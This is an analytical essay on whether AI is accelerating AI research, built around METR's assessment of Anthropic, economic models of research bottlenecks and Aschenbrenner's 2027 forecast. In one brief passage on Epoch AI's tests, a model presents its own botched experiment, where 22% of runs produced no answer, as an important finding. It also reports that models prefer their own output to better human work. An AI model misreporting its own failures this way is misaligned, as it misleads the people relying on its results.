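Faster progress could have other causes, such as larger training runs or more staff. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025, but guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80%. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause.

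The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's progress, not of all its progress. At 1.9 times the old rate, the lab makes an extra 0.9 years' worth of progress each year. If AI caused 80% of that, it added about 0.7 years' worth, which by itself would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the total speed-up were 1.3 times, the same share would mean that AI increased the rate of progress by only about a quarter.

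According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner bases his estimate of the current speed-up on METR's 1.9-fold figure and 80% share. But METR studied only Anthropic, which may use AI more heavily in its research than any other company. His range of 1.5 to 2 may therefore be right for Anthropic but too high for the rest of the field. Any overestimate would also affect his forecast for 2027, which builds on the current speed-up.

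### From a researcher's day to the lab's progress

Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

METR has good reason to distrust such reports. In METR's own trials (2026), experienced programmers in early 2025 took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR thinks AI had probably become more helpful by early 2026, but it could no longer measure the change well, partly because it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models were not yet automating research. METR said that the sample was too small, that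 the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

A twelvefold gain for each researcher and a twofold gain for the lab could still both be roughly right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how, working backward from overall progress to the labor needed to produce it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

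Chips supply part of the progress, so algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total rate of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Better algorithms in turn require both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function. With equal weights, it looks like this:

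rate of algorithmic progress = √(research labor) × √(computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of research takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times, which gives Cotra's range of four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the lab needs still more labor to keep up that pace. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times the labor, close to what Anthropic's staff reported.

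The match is encouraging, but it depends heavily on assuming equal weights. For algorithms to improve three times as fast, the lab needs only about five times the labor if labor counts for 70% and computing power for 30%, but nearly 40 times if the weights are reversed. Nobody has measured these weights well, and an emoji poll can't be used to determine them. The calculation does show that a large gain for each researcher needn't produce an equally large gain in progress.

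One researcher interviewed by METR said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for chips, and its result may be useless.

### What outsiders can check

Readers can't check most of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. METR could say where the cuts affected its conclusions, and it listed the important cuts in a table. It still wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much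 more than would be ideal".

The missing evidence might not convince a skeptic either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic also had a financial interest in the result. It was preparing to list its shares while METR was doing its work, and a company whose AI is speeding up its own research is easier to sell to investors. But its public statements that summer were cautious. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and described a higher figure as plausible.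 METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. Anthropic probably would not have kept the larger number private if it had been set on exaggerating.

METR's record is another reason to take its judgment seriously. It had publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence six months earlier, and it kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find much acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR found a factor of about two after seeing data that outsiders have not seen, and its conclusion did not depend on benchmarks alone.

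The limit to well-specified tasks is harder to overcome. Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, while real research also includes choosing questions and judging results. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit when it summarizes the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference between models' performance on benchmarks and in real work. Naam uses benchmark scores to estimate how long a task models should be able to complete with 80% reliability, then compares this with OpenAI's records of its researchers' real work. The benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as the one from real work, and for Google it is 41 times as long. Naam also finds that the length of tasks that agents handled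 reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends implied.

Real requests are often vague, and some may be impossible, so the tasks themselves explain part of this gap. But the slower growth is a serious problem for treating AECI as a measure of research ability. Models could be improving on benchmarks twice as fast as before while improving at the messy parts of research at closer to the old pace. METR has been trying to improve its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

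### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling risks from its models, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for crossing it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

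In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment a few days later and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had on 15 July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

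The second condition is easier to satisfy, because it requires only that AI plausibly caused the increase, and METR thinks AI probably caused most of it. The first condition is less certain to be met than Cotra's reading suggests, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compares recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may include a slow stretch. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's best earlier period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, for example, a speed-up of 1.9 times by METR's measure would be about 1.6 times by Anthropic's.

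Cotra may still be right, since METR's range extends well above two. The policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the company could cross its threshold by revising a forecast, before any benchmark shows that progress has doubled.

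## How 2027 could hold three years of progress, and what could prevent it

In the model behind Aschenbrenner's forecast, 2027 brings two to six years of progress, with a median of about three. 晓静 reports that these are years at the pace of 2024, but also describes the forecast as more progress than in the past three years combined. That is a stronger claim, because if all of 2026 ran at 1.5 to 2 times the normal pace, as Aschenbrenner estimates for the present, then 2024 through 2026 already brought 3.5 to 4 normal years of progress.

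### The arithmetic

In a normal year, chips and algorithms each add half an OOM of effective compute. Since Aschenbrenner doesn't expect AI to loosen the limits on hardware until 2028, the simplest model of 2027 keeps chips at their usual rate of growth and lets algorithms improve s times as fast as usual:

years of progress in 2027 = 0.5 + 0.5 × s

| Speed-up in algorithms (s) | Years of progress | Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute |
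|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 | 1.5 | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 3 | 2 | 30-fold | 100-fold |
| 5 | 3 | 300-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 11 | 6 | 300,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

This calculation is a reconstruction. It fits Aschenbrenner's estimates for the present (2 to 3 times the normal pace for algorithms, 1.5 to 2 times overall), but press accounts of the letter don't describe how the fund's model works, and the model may include something else, such as faster growth in chips. If only algorithms accelerate, his forecast requires the speed-ups of 5 and 11.

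If algorithms are already improving three times as fast as normal, 2027 will hold two years of progress, the low end of his range, even without further acceleration. If they are improving only twice as fast, 2027 would hold 1.5 years of progress at that pace.

To reach the median, the speed-up in algorithms has to average 5 over the year. If it starts at 2.5 in January and grows by the same percentage every month, it has to reach almost 9 by the end of December. METR's baseline for Anthropic ends in October 2025, so the speed-up went from about 1 to between 2 and 3 in roughly a year. If it grows by the same factor again, 2027 will hold between 1.9 and 3.2 years of progress. His median is near the top of that range, so it depends on the past year's acceleration continuing and on the higher estimates of it being right.

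The six-year case is much harder to believe. The speed-up would have to average 11, so it would have to climb from 2.5 to about 30 by December. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected a tenfold speed-up only once AI could do a researcher's whole job. He now expects that full automation at the end of 2027, so for most of the year his top estimate would require its benefits before it arrives.

Even the median would be extraordinary by past standards. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Three years of progress in 2027 would require a 300-fold gain from algorithms in twelve months. The comparison is loose because the 700-fold figure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later improvements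 in what models can do.

Nobody knows the normal pace of algorithmic progress exactly, but the speedup needed to fit three years of progress into 2027 doesn't depend heavily on it. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect for the most advanced models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. At 2.5-fold, algorithms would have to improve 5.5 times as fast as normal, and at tenfold, four times as fast. The hardware half of the baseline is more certain. One estimate in the same paper is that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

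Huxiu objects that the forecast multiplies two trends, chips and algorithms, and that total growth halves if either one slows. In a normal year, that is true if one of them stops growing entirely. But if 2027 held three years of progress, chips would directly contribute only 0.5 of the year's three orders of magnitude. If the supply of chips stopped growing and algorithms somehow kept improving at five times their old pace, the year would still hold 2.5 years of progress. The greater danger from a chip shortage is that researchers could no longer test their ideas.

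### Fifty times the code, twice the experiments

Aschenbrenner concedes that researchers may write 50 times as much code but run only twice as many experiments. The effect on progress would then depend on how well extra work can replace extra experiments.

Suppose a lab wants to find the best of ten training methods. It can run all ten, or its researchers can study old results, rule out eight and run the remaining two. A lab with many AI researchers can get by with few chips if they can reliably rule out bad methods this way, but if only a full training run reveals which method works, the extra researchers will mostly be waiting for chips.

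Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights on work and experiments, it is:

speed of research = (½ × W^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

W is the factor by which research work has grown, and E is the factor by which experiments have grown. The exponent ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is 0, the two are strict complements, like left and right shoes, and the scarcer one limits progress. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that Cotra used.

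If work is measured by code, W = 50 and E = 2. The gain is then √(50 × 2), or tenfold, at σ = 1, but only twofold at σ = 0. At σ = 0.5, it is 1 divided by the average of 1/50 and 1/2, which is 1/0.26, or about 3.8-fold.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up in research | Years of progress in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 9.5 |

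The last column assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up as much as research does, which ignores diminishing returns. Even so, Aschenbrenner's whole range of two to six years corresponds to σ values from about 0.4 to 1.1.

If σ is below 1, there is also a limit to how much adding agents can speed up research. At σ = 0.5, a lab that runs twice as many experiments can never do research more than four times as fast, however many agents it has. That is less than the fivefold speed-up needed to fit three years of progress into 2027.

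Aschenbrenner's estimate for the present suggests that more code has so far led to rather little progress. If 50 times the code and twice the experiments make algorithms improve only two to three times as fast, then σ is at most about 0.4. Alternatively, 50 times the code may represent far less than 50 times the research. With equal weights and σ = 1, a lab running twice as many experiments would need only 2 to 4.5 times as much work for the same speed-up. The second explanation is more likely, since Anthropic warned that its code counts overstate productivity. In either case, another large rise in code output would be weak evidence that 2027 will hold three years of progress.

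Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that if computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers, and labs respond by using much more of it per researcher, the two are probably easy to substitute. They fitted the data to two versions of the CES function. A later paper they wrote with Cunningham and colleagues calls those findings inconclusive. The data also end before AI agents did much research, so they describe a trade-off between chips and people. AI agents might substitute for experiments better than people do, because they can read every old result, or worse, if they have poorer judgment about which experiments matter.

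A lab can't easily free up much more computing power for experiments by reallocating its chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments. If the split is still similar, giving up final runs would increase the power available for experiments by only about a ninth. The agents also need chips to run on, so a lab that adds agents without adding hardware has less computing power left to test their ideas.

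### When better AI isn't enough

Even a lab with plenty of chips may find each improvement harder than the last. Cunningham and colleagues show that an "intelligence explosion" need not follow from building a machine more intelligent than people, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because such a machine could design still better machines.

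They express this as a condition with three parts. AI progress keeps accelerating without any growth in chips or staff only if

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Each part is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. For example, if a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, the return to research is 1. If the product of all three is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If the product is below 1, progress slows unless the lab keeps adding chips or people.

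The return to research is the easiest part to estimate. It equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff and computing power. In the paper's estimates, staff at the leading labs grows two- to threefold a year and chips grow about 3.3-fold. If salaries make up about a third of the cost, as one of the paper's sources found for training models, total effort grows about threefold a year. The return would then be about 1 if algorithmic efficiency also grows threefold a year, and about 2 under the tenfold estimate. This rough calculation follows the paper's method, but these returns are not the paper's own estimates.

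Aschenbrenner's 2024 figures, which left out the growth in chips, implied a return of 2. Whether progress slows depends on the return. If a lab improves its algorithms tenfold and uses them to run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, and labor counts for half of research effort, that effort rises √10-fold, or about 3.2-fold. With a return of 1, the next tenfold gain needs ten times the effort, so progress slows. A return of 2 lowers the effort needed to about 3.2 times, which the lab has, so the pace stays steady.

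Better AI adds researchers and also makes each one more capable, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the combined effect. They calculate that the loop can sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they use to measure capability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents came out. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per point and fourfold at 15%.

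By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it would need to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and warn of "vast uncertainty in both the data and model". They had no data on how much computing power labs use to run AI for research, and estimates of training compute for models released since 2024 are poor. They also think the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out the loop soon becoming self-sustaining. In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck "overwhelming" and could not exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

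A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose growth in chips and staff brings one unit of progress, and each unit of progress makes AI useful enough to bring another 0.6 units. The total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, or 2.5. A loop of strength 0.6 therefore eventually makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without it. Aschenbrenner's median and top estimates require speed-ups of about 5 and 11, which correspond to strengths of 0.8 and 0.91. At a strength of 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

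So 2027 could hold three years of progress without an intelligence explosion, and evidence that the loop falls short of the threshold doesn't refute the forecast. METR's estimate for Anthropic, with 80% of the speed-up credited to AI, also implies a loop strength of about 0.6 by this arithmetic. The agreement gives that figure some support because the two estimates use different data, but both are very rough.

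Timing is a bigger problem for the forecast. The sum takes many rounds to approach its total, and each round takes time because people or agents have to run experiments, train a better model and put it to work. If a round takes three months, a loop of strength 0.8 that starts from nothing reaches a speed-up of only 3.4 after a year, short of its eventual total of 5. The loop already has a year's head start at Anthropic, but averaging 5 over all of 2027 would probably still require a loop stronger than 0.8 or much shorter rounds.

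*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) also stresses the time per round, which it calls the generation time. It gives a mathematical argument that AI capabilities can't head to infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time quickly shrinks to almost nothing. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never heads to infinity by a fixed date, and Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 requires nothing more extreme than that.

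The loop could also weaken after a promising start. AI helps most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help less with designing new kinds of models. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training. If AI cuts the cost of one by 90%, the total falls from 100 to 55. If AI makes that step free, the total falls to 50, and no further improvement there will help. Some steps also can't be improved indefinitely. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. A lab could therefore have one excellent year of easy gains followed by a disappointing one, a pattern the paper calls a "growth spurt".

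### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI already helps improve itself and is superhuman at some narrow tasks. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) thinks current data suggest that even fully autonomous self-improvement would not lead to runaway progress. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself.

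He argues that impressive figures about AI get smaller the closer they come to measuring real results. Ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the old pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. A lab might therefore need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

This last argument is his strongest. On the estimates above, labs have had to roughly triple their research effort every year to keep algorithms improving at the normal rate. They can't hire at that pace for long. If staff growth slows, some of the agents' work will only replace work by people the lab would otherwise have hired. That work would be valuable, but it wouldn't speed up progress.

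Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is harder to accept. He puts it at a tenth to a fifth of the strength needed. In the model he uses, by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop that weak would eventually make algorithms improve only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, and total progress would speed up by little more than a tenth. Five weeks after his essay, METR published estimates of the speed-up for Anthropic. The lowest, 1.1, would fit Naam's figure, but the main estimate would not.

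However, the economists' estimate may be too high because it depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and METR's own trials give reasons to distrust such reports. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's data about its research, which reflect real work better than benchmarks do. Progress on vague or open-ended research could have sped up by much less than METR's figure, in which case the loop's strength would be between the two estimates. At a strength of 0.4, for example, algorithms would eventually improve about 1.7 times as fast, which amounts to 1.3 years of progress a year.

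Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are badly needed. He also expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. So he is mainly arguing against a sudden jump to superintelligence. Two years' worth of progress in 2027 wouldn't contradict that argument, though it would be hard to reconcile with his numbers.

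In October, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) extended his doubts to large groups of agents working in parallel. This matters for the forecast because a lab can add copies of a model much more quickly than it can build a better one. Aschenbrenner's best counterexample is OpenAI's group of about 10,000 agents, which solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But those agents were working toward a proof that a computer could check, and a lab testing 10,000 ideas for a better model has no equally easy way to find the good ones.

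### Patel's case for a compressed year

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks AI is about to do to AI research what it did to mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, they had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel concludes that once AI automates AI research, a great deal of progress will happen in a single year, and he expects this soon enough to bring superintelligence by 2030.

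A common objection is that AI proves theorems but doesn't ask deep questions or open new fields. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this objection in a recent essay that Patel quotes, and Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. Mathematicians may care most about new concepts, but AI labs will use a training method that works even if no one understands why. Steadily working through thousands of possible improvements would therefore be worth much more in AI research than in mathematics.

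Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already recognized the value of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, which lets a model draw on distant parts of a text and makes training easier to spread across many chips. On this view, the ideas were available, but nobody had combined them. Patel expects AI to be unusually good at combining existing ideas because it is persistent and knows the neighboring fields.

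If Douglas is right, the example is good evidence that research labor can be the bottleneck, and that some discoveries come late because too few people are looking. But finding an idea early doesn't guarantee its full benefit early, because a design that makes good use of many chips is worth less to researchers who have few of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improve 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, and note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power. Inventing the transformer in 2015 would still have been a major advance, but it might not have given a full two-year lead right away.

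The comparison with mathematics has a similar weakness. A computer can check a finished proof for very little money, so an agent can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. In AI research, checking an idea usually means training a model. Small models are cheaper to train, but some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and the lab finds this out only by training the large one. AI research therefore most resembles mathematics in areas where tests are quick and cheap, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the growth spurts in those same areas.

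Patel's argument supports one very productive year better than it supports continued acceleration. If AI quickly connects existing ideas that people have not yet connected, it will use up the easiest connections first. That could be enough for Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027, which needs only one such year. His forecast for 2028 also depends on what remains to be found afterward.

### Whether the bottlenecks only slow it down

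Aschenbrenner says the chip shortage and the need for human judgment will slow self-improvement but won't prevent a marked acceleration over the next two years. He is probably right that they won't prevent it. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Experiments per researcher have leveled off at OpenAI, which is evidence against his view, but even if research labor and experiments are strict complements, progress would still accelerate somewhat as long as labs keep running more experiments.

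But his forecast has dates, so a slowdown would be enough to make it wrong. If bottlenecks cut the average speed-up in algorithms from 5 to 2.5, 2027 would hold 1.75 years of progress instead of three. At that rate, three years' worth would take until about September 2028. AI would still be improving much faster than it used to, but nearly every date in the letter would be too early.

The need for human judgment could impose a limit of this size by itself. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research could go no more than five times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work that falls between clearly defined tasks, such as deciding what the next task should be. He says that software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code release new versions only moderately faster than before, and that the benefit to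 users is unclear. An AI lab may gain more, because software companies must also satisfy customers and maintain old products, but these companies are the closest precedent so far.

The shortage of experiments might ease if labs earned enough to buy many more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and say individual companies are clearly already in it, but they expect it to work more slowly than the loop through algorithms. Power stations and chip factories also take time to build, even with enough money. Huxiu notes that transformers, gas turbines and grid connections take years to arrive. The chips labs use in 2027 will therefore depend mostly on orders they have already placed.

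The remaining option is to get more out of each experiment. If AI researchers chose and designed experiments well enough to learn twice as much from each, running twice as many would be like running four times as many. With strict complements, 2027 would then hold 2.5 years of progress instead of 1.5. At σ = 0.5, it would hold about 4.2 instead of 2.4. Doubling code from 50 to 100 times its old level would add nothing in the first case and less than a tenth of a year in the second.

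## From automated research at Anthropic to superintelligence in 2028

AI research can speed up as much as Aschenbrenner expects only if people eventually stop taking part in most of it. According to 凤凰网, his dates for this come from a hypothetical curve, in which AI does half of Anthropic's research without people by June 2027 and 95% by November. He had almost no data to fit a curve to, because AI still does very little research entirely without people.

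### The curve behind the dates

A share that grows from almost nothing to almost everything often follows an S-shaped path, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. The figures below are a reconstruction based on a logistic curve, the standard formula for such a path, that passes through Aschenbrenner's two dates. His own curve may have a different shape.

On a logistic curve, the ratio of automated work to human work grows by the same factor every month. The ratio is 1 at 50% automation and 19 (95 to 5) at 95%, so it has to grow 19-fold between June and November 2027, or 1.8-fold a month. Going back seven months from June at that rate gives a ratio of about 1 to 62 in November 2026, which means Claude would be doing about 1.6% of the work by itself.

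Growth that fast has a precedent. Patel cites an Anthropic report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. The ratio of work that Claude led to work that it didn't therefore grew at least 35-fold in six months, which is also about 1.8-fold a month. If that continued, Claude would have led half the work by around October 2026 and would lead 95% by March 2027. The letter's corresponding dates for full automation are each about eight months later. Aschenbrenner may have assumed that full automation would follow the same path with a delay, though the match could be a coincidence.

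Leading a project is a lower standard than doing all of the work. A person may still catch the one mistake that would have ruined the project, and that last bit of supervision may not disappear as quickly as the rest.

The dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If Claude now does 0.8% of the work by itself instead of 1.6%, each date moves back about five weeks. But if the ratio grows by about a third each month instead of 80%, Claude reaches 95% at the end of 2028, a year later than it would with 80% growth. Aschenbrenner expects some of the underlying activity to grow even more slowly. According to Huxiu, he extrapolates from 19 agent-hours per researcher-hour at the end of August to 49 at the end of December, which is growth of about 27% a month.

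### Why the last few percent matter

With 95% of the work automated, the remaining 5% limits research to 20 times its old speed, even if AI does its share instantly. With half automated, the limit is twice the old speed. The same calculation gives a ceiling for each month on the reconstructed curve:

| Month | Share Claude does by itself | Maximum speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 1.6% | 1.02 times |
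| March 2027 | 15% | 1.2 times |
| June 2027 | 50% | 2 times |
| August 2027 | 76% | 4.2 times |
| November 2027 | 95% | 20 times |
| December 2027 | 97% | 35 times |

These ceilings don't count AI's help with work people still do, which is nearly all of its contribution today. Automating 1.6% of the work can't speed up research by more than 2%, yet Aschenbrenner thinks algorithms are already improving two to three times as fast as before.

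The ceiling averages about 7 over 2027. That is high enough for the fivefold speed-up in algorithms that three years of progress would require, but three-quarters of the total comes from the last three months. If the curve runs two months late, the average falls to about 3. Help with the remaining human work could make up some of the difference, but a small delay in automation would still move a large part of the expected progress from 2027 to 2028.

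The ceilings also assume that the automated share is a share of time. 晓静 describes the 95% as a share of research tasks, which may be quite different. Suppose a project has 95 tasks that take an hour each and five that take 19 hours each. The five long tasks take up half the time, so automating the other 95 would only double the speed. A lab is likely to automate its short, routine tasks first, which would leave people with the long ones.

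Aschenbrenner next predicts a superhuman automated AI researcher by the end of 2027, which goes further than the curve implies. The curve is logistic, so it never quite reaches 100%. It passes 99% in early February 2028 and 99.9% in June. For Claude to do a researcher's whole job by December 2027, it would have to master the final tasks faster than the curve implies, or a lab would have to be able to do without those tasks.

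### How AI does on real research work

For Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's employees do and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best result was on a data center analysis task, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

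Each score is the share of checklist items that the model's work satisfies. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Their earlier round of the test, in October, had 11 tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes these as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

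Some of the failures would be serious in an AI lab. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the tested models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In the November round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the main results and preferred their own output to better work by people.

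An average of 82% doesn't mean AI is 82% of the way to doing the job, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, models may be satisfying the easier items on the checklist. In October the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in that round if an employee had submitted it.

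Still, the results don't contradict Aschenbrenner's curve, which has Claude fully automating only a percent or two of the work by now. They also suggest how the share could rise suddenly. A model that falls just short of the standard on many tasks automates none of them, and a slightly better model might automate most. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude gained 17 points in about six weeks and OpenAI's model gained none. Epoch AI has also dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and that work is now partly automated.

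Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so its work only partly resembles a lab's. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a more direct test, InnovationEval. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

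That is only one invention, and a lab could make many more attempts. But it tests the ability that matters most for the months after November 2027, when AI would be doing almost all of the research and would have to come up with the new ideas.

Agents do better when they can combine existing methods. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, describes FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing power for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. With more money, stronger agents reliably produced better models. In 28% of the runs, agents trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one. Much of a lab's work consists of combining existing methods, so AI could take over a large share of that work while people still come up with most of the new methods.

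### Mathematics as a leading indicator

Aschenbrenner treats AI's progress in mathematics as an early sign of its progress in other fields. Huxiu reports that he puts mathematics six to nine months ahead of coding, and coding 12 to 18 months ahead of other office work. If he is right, AI should transform programming and then most other office jobs, on a schedule that can be estimated from its progress in mathematics.

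AI systems have made major advances in mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. By November, OpenAI had a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces between elementary particles. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

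Computers can check all three proofs. The first version of the Riemann proof was 17.4 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. No person could have read the original, but the software could verify every step. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists OpenAI had appointed affirmed the computer-checked version of the Yang–Mills proof while the 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished.

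If we count Aschenbrenner's lags from the Navier–Stokes proof, AI would reach a comparable achievement in coding between March and June 2027, and in other office work between March and December 2028. These ranges agree well with his dates for half-automated research and for superintelligence. But it's hard to say what a comparable achievement would be, because no single event, like the proof of a famous theorem, would show that AI had mastered management or accounting.

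The order of the fields also seems to depend on who built the model. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Some of the lag between mathematics and coding may therefore reflect OpenAI's strengths rather than a general rule about which abilities come first.

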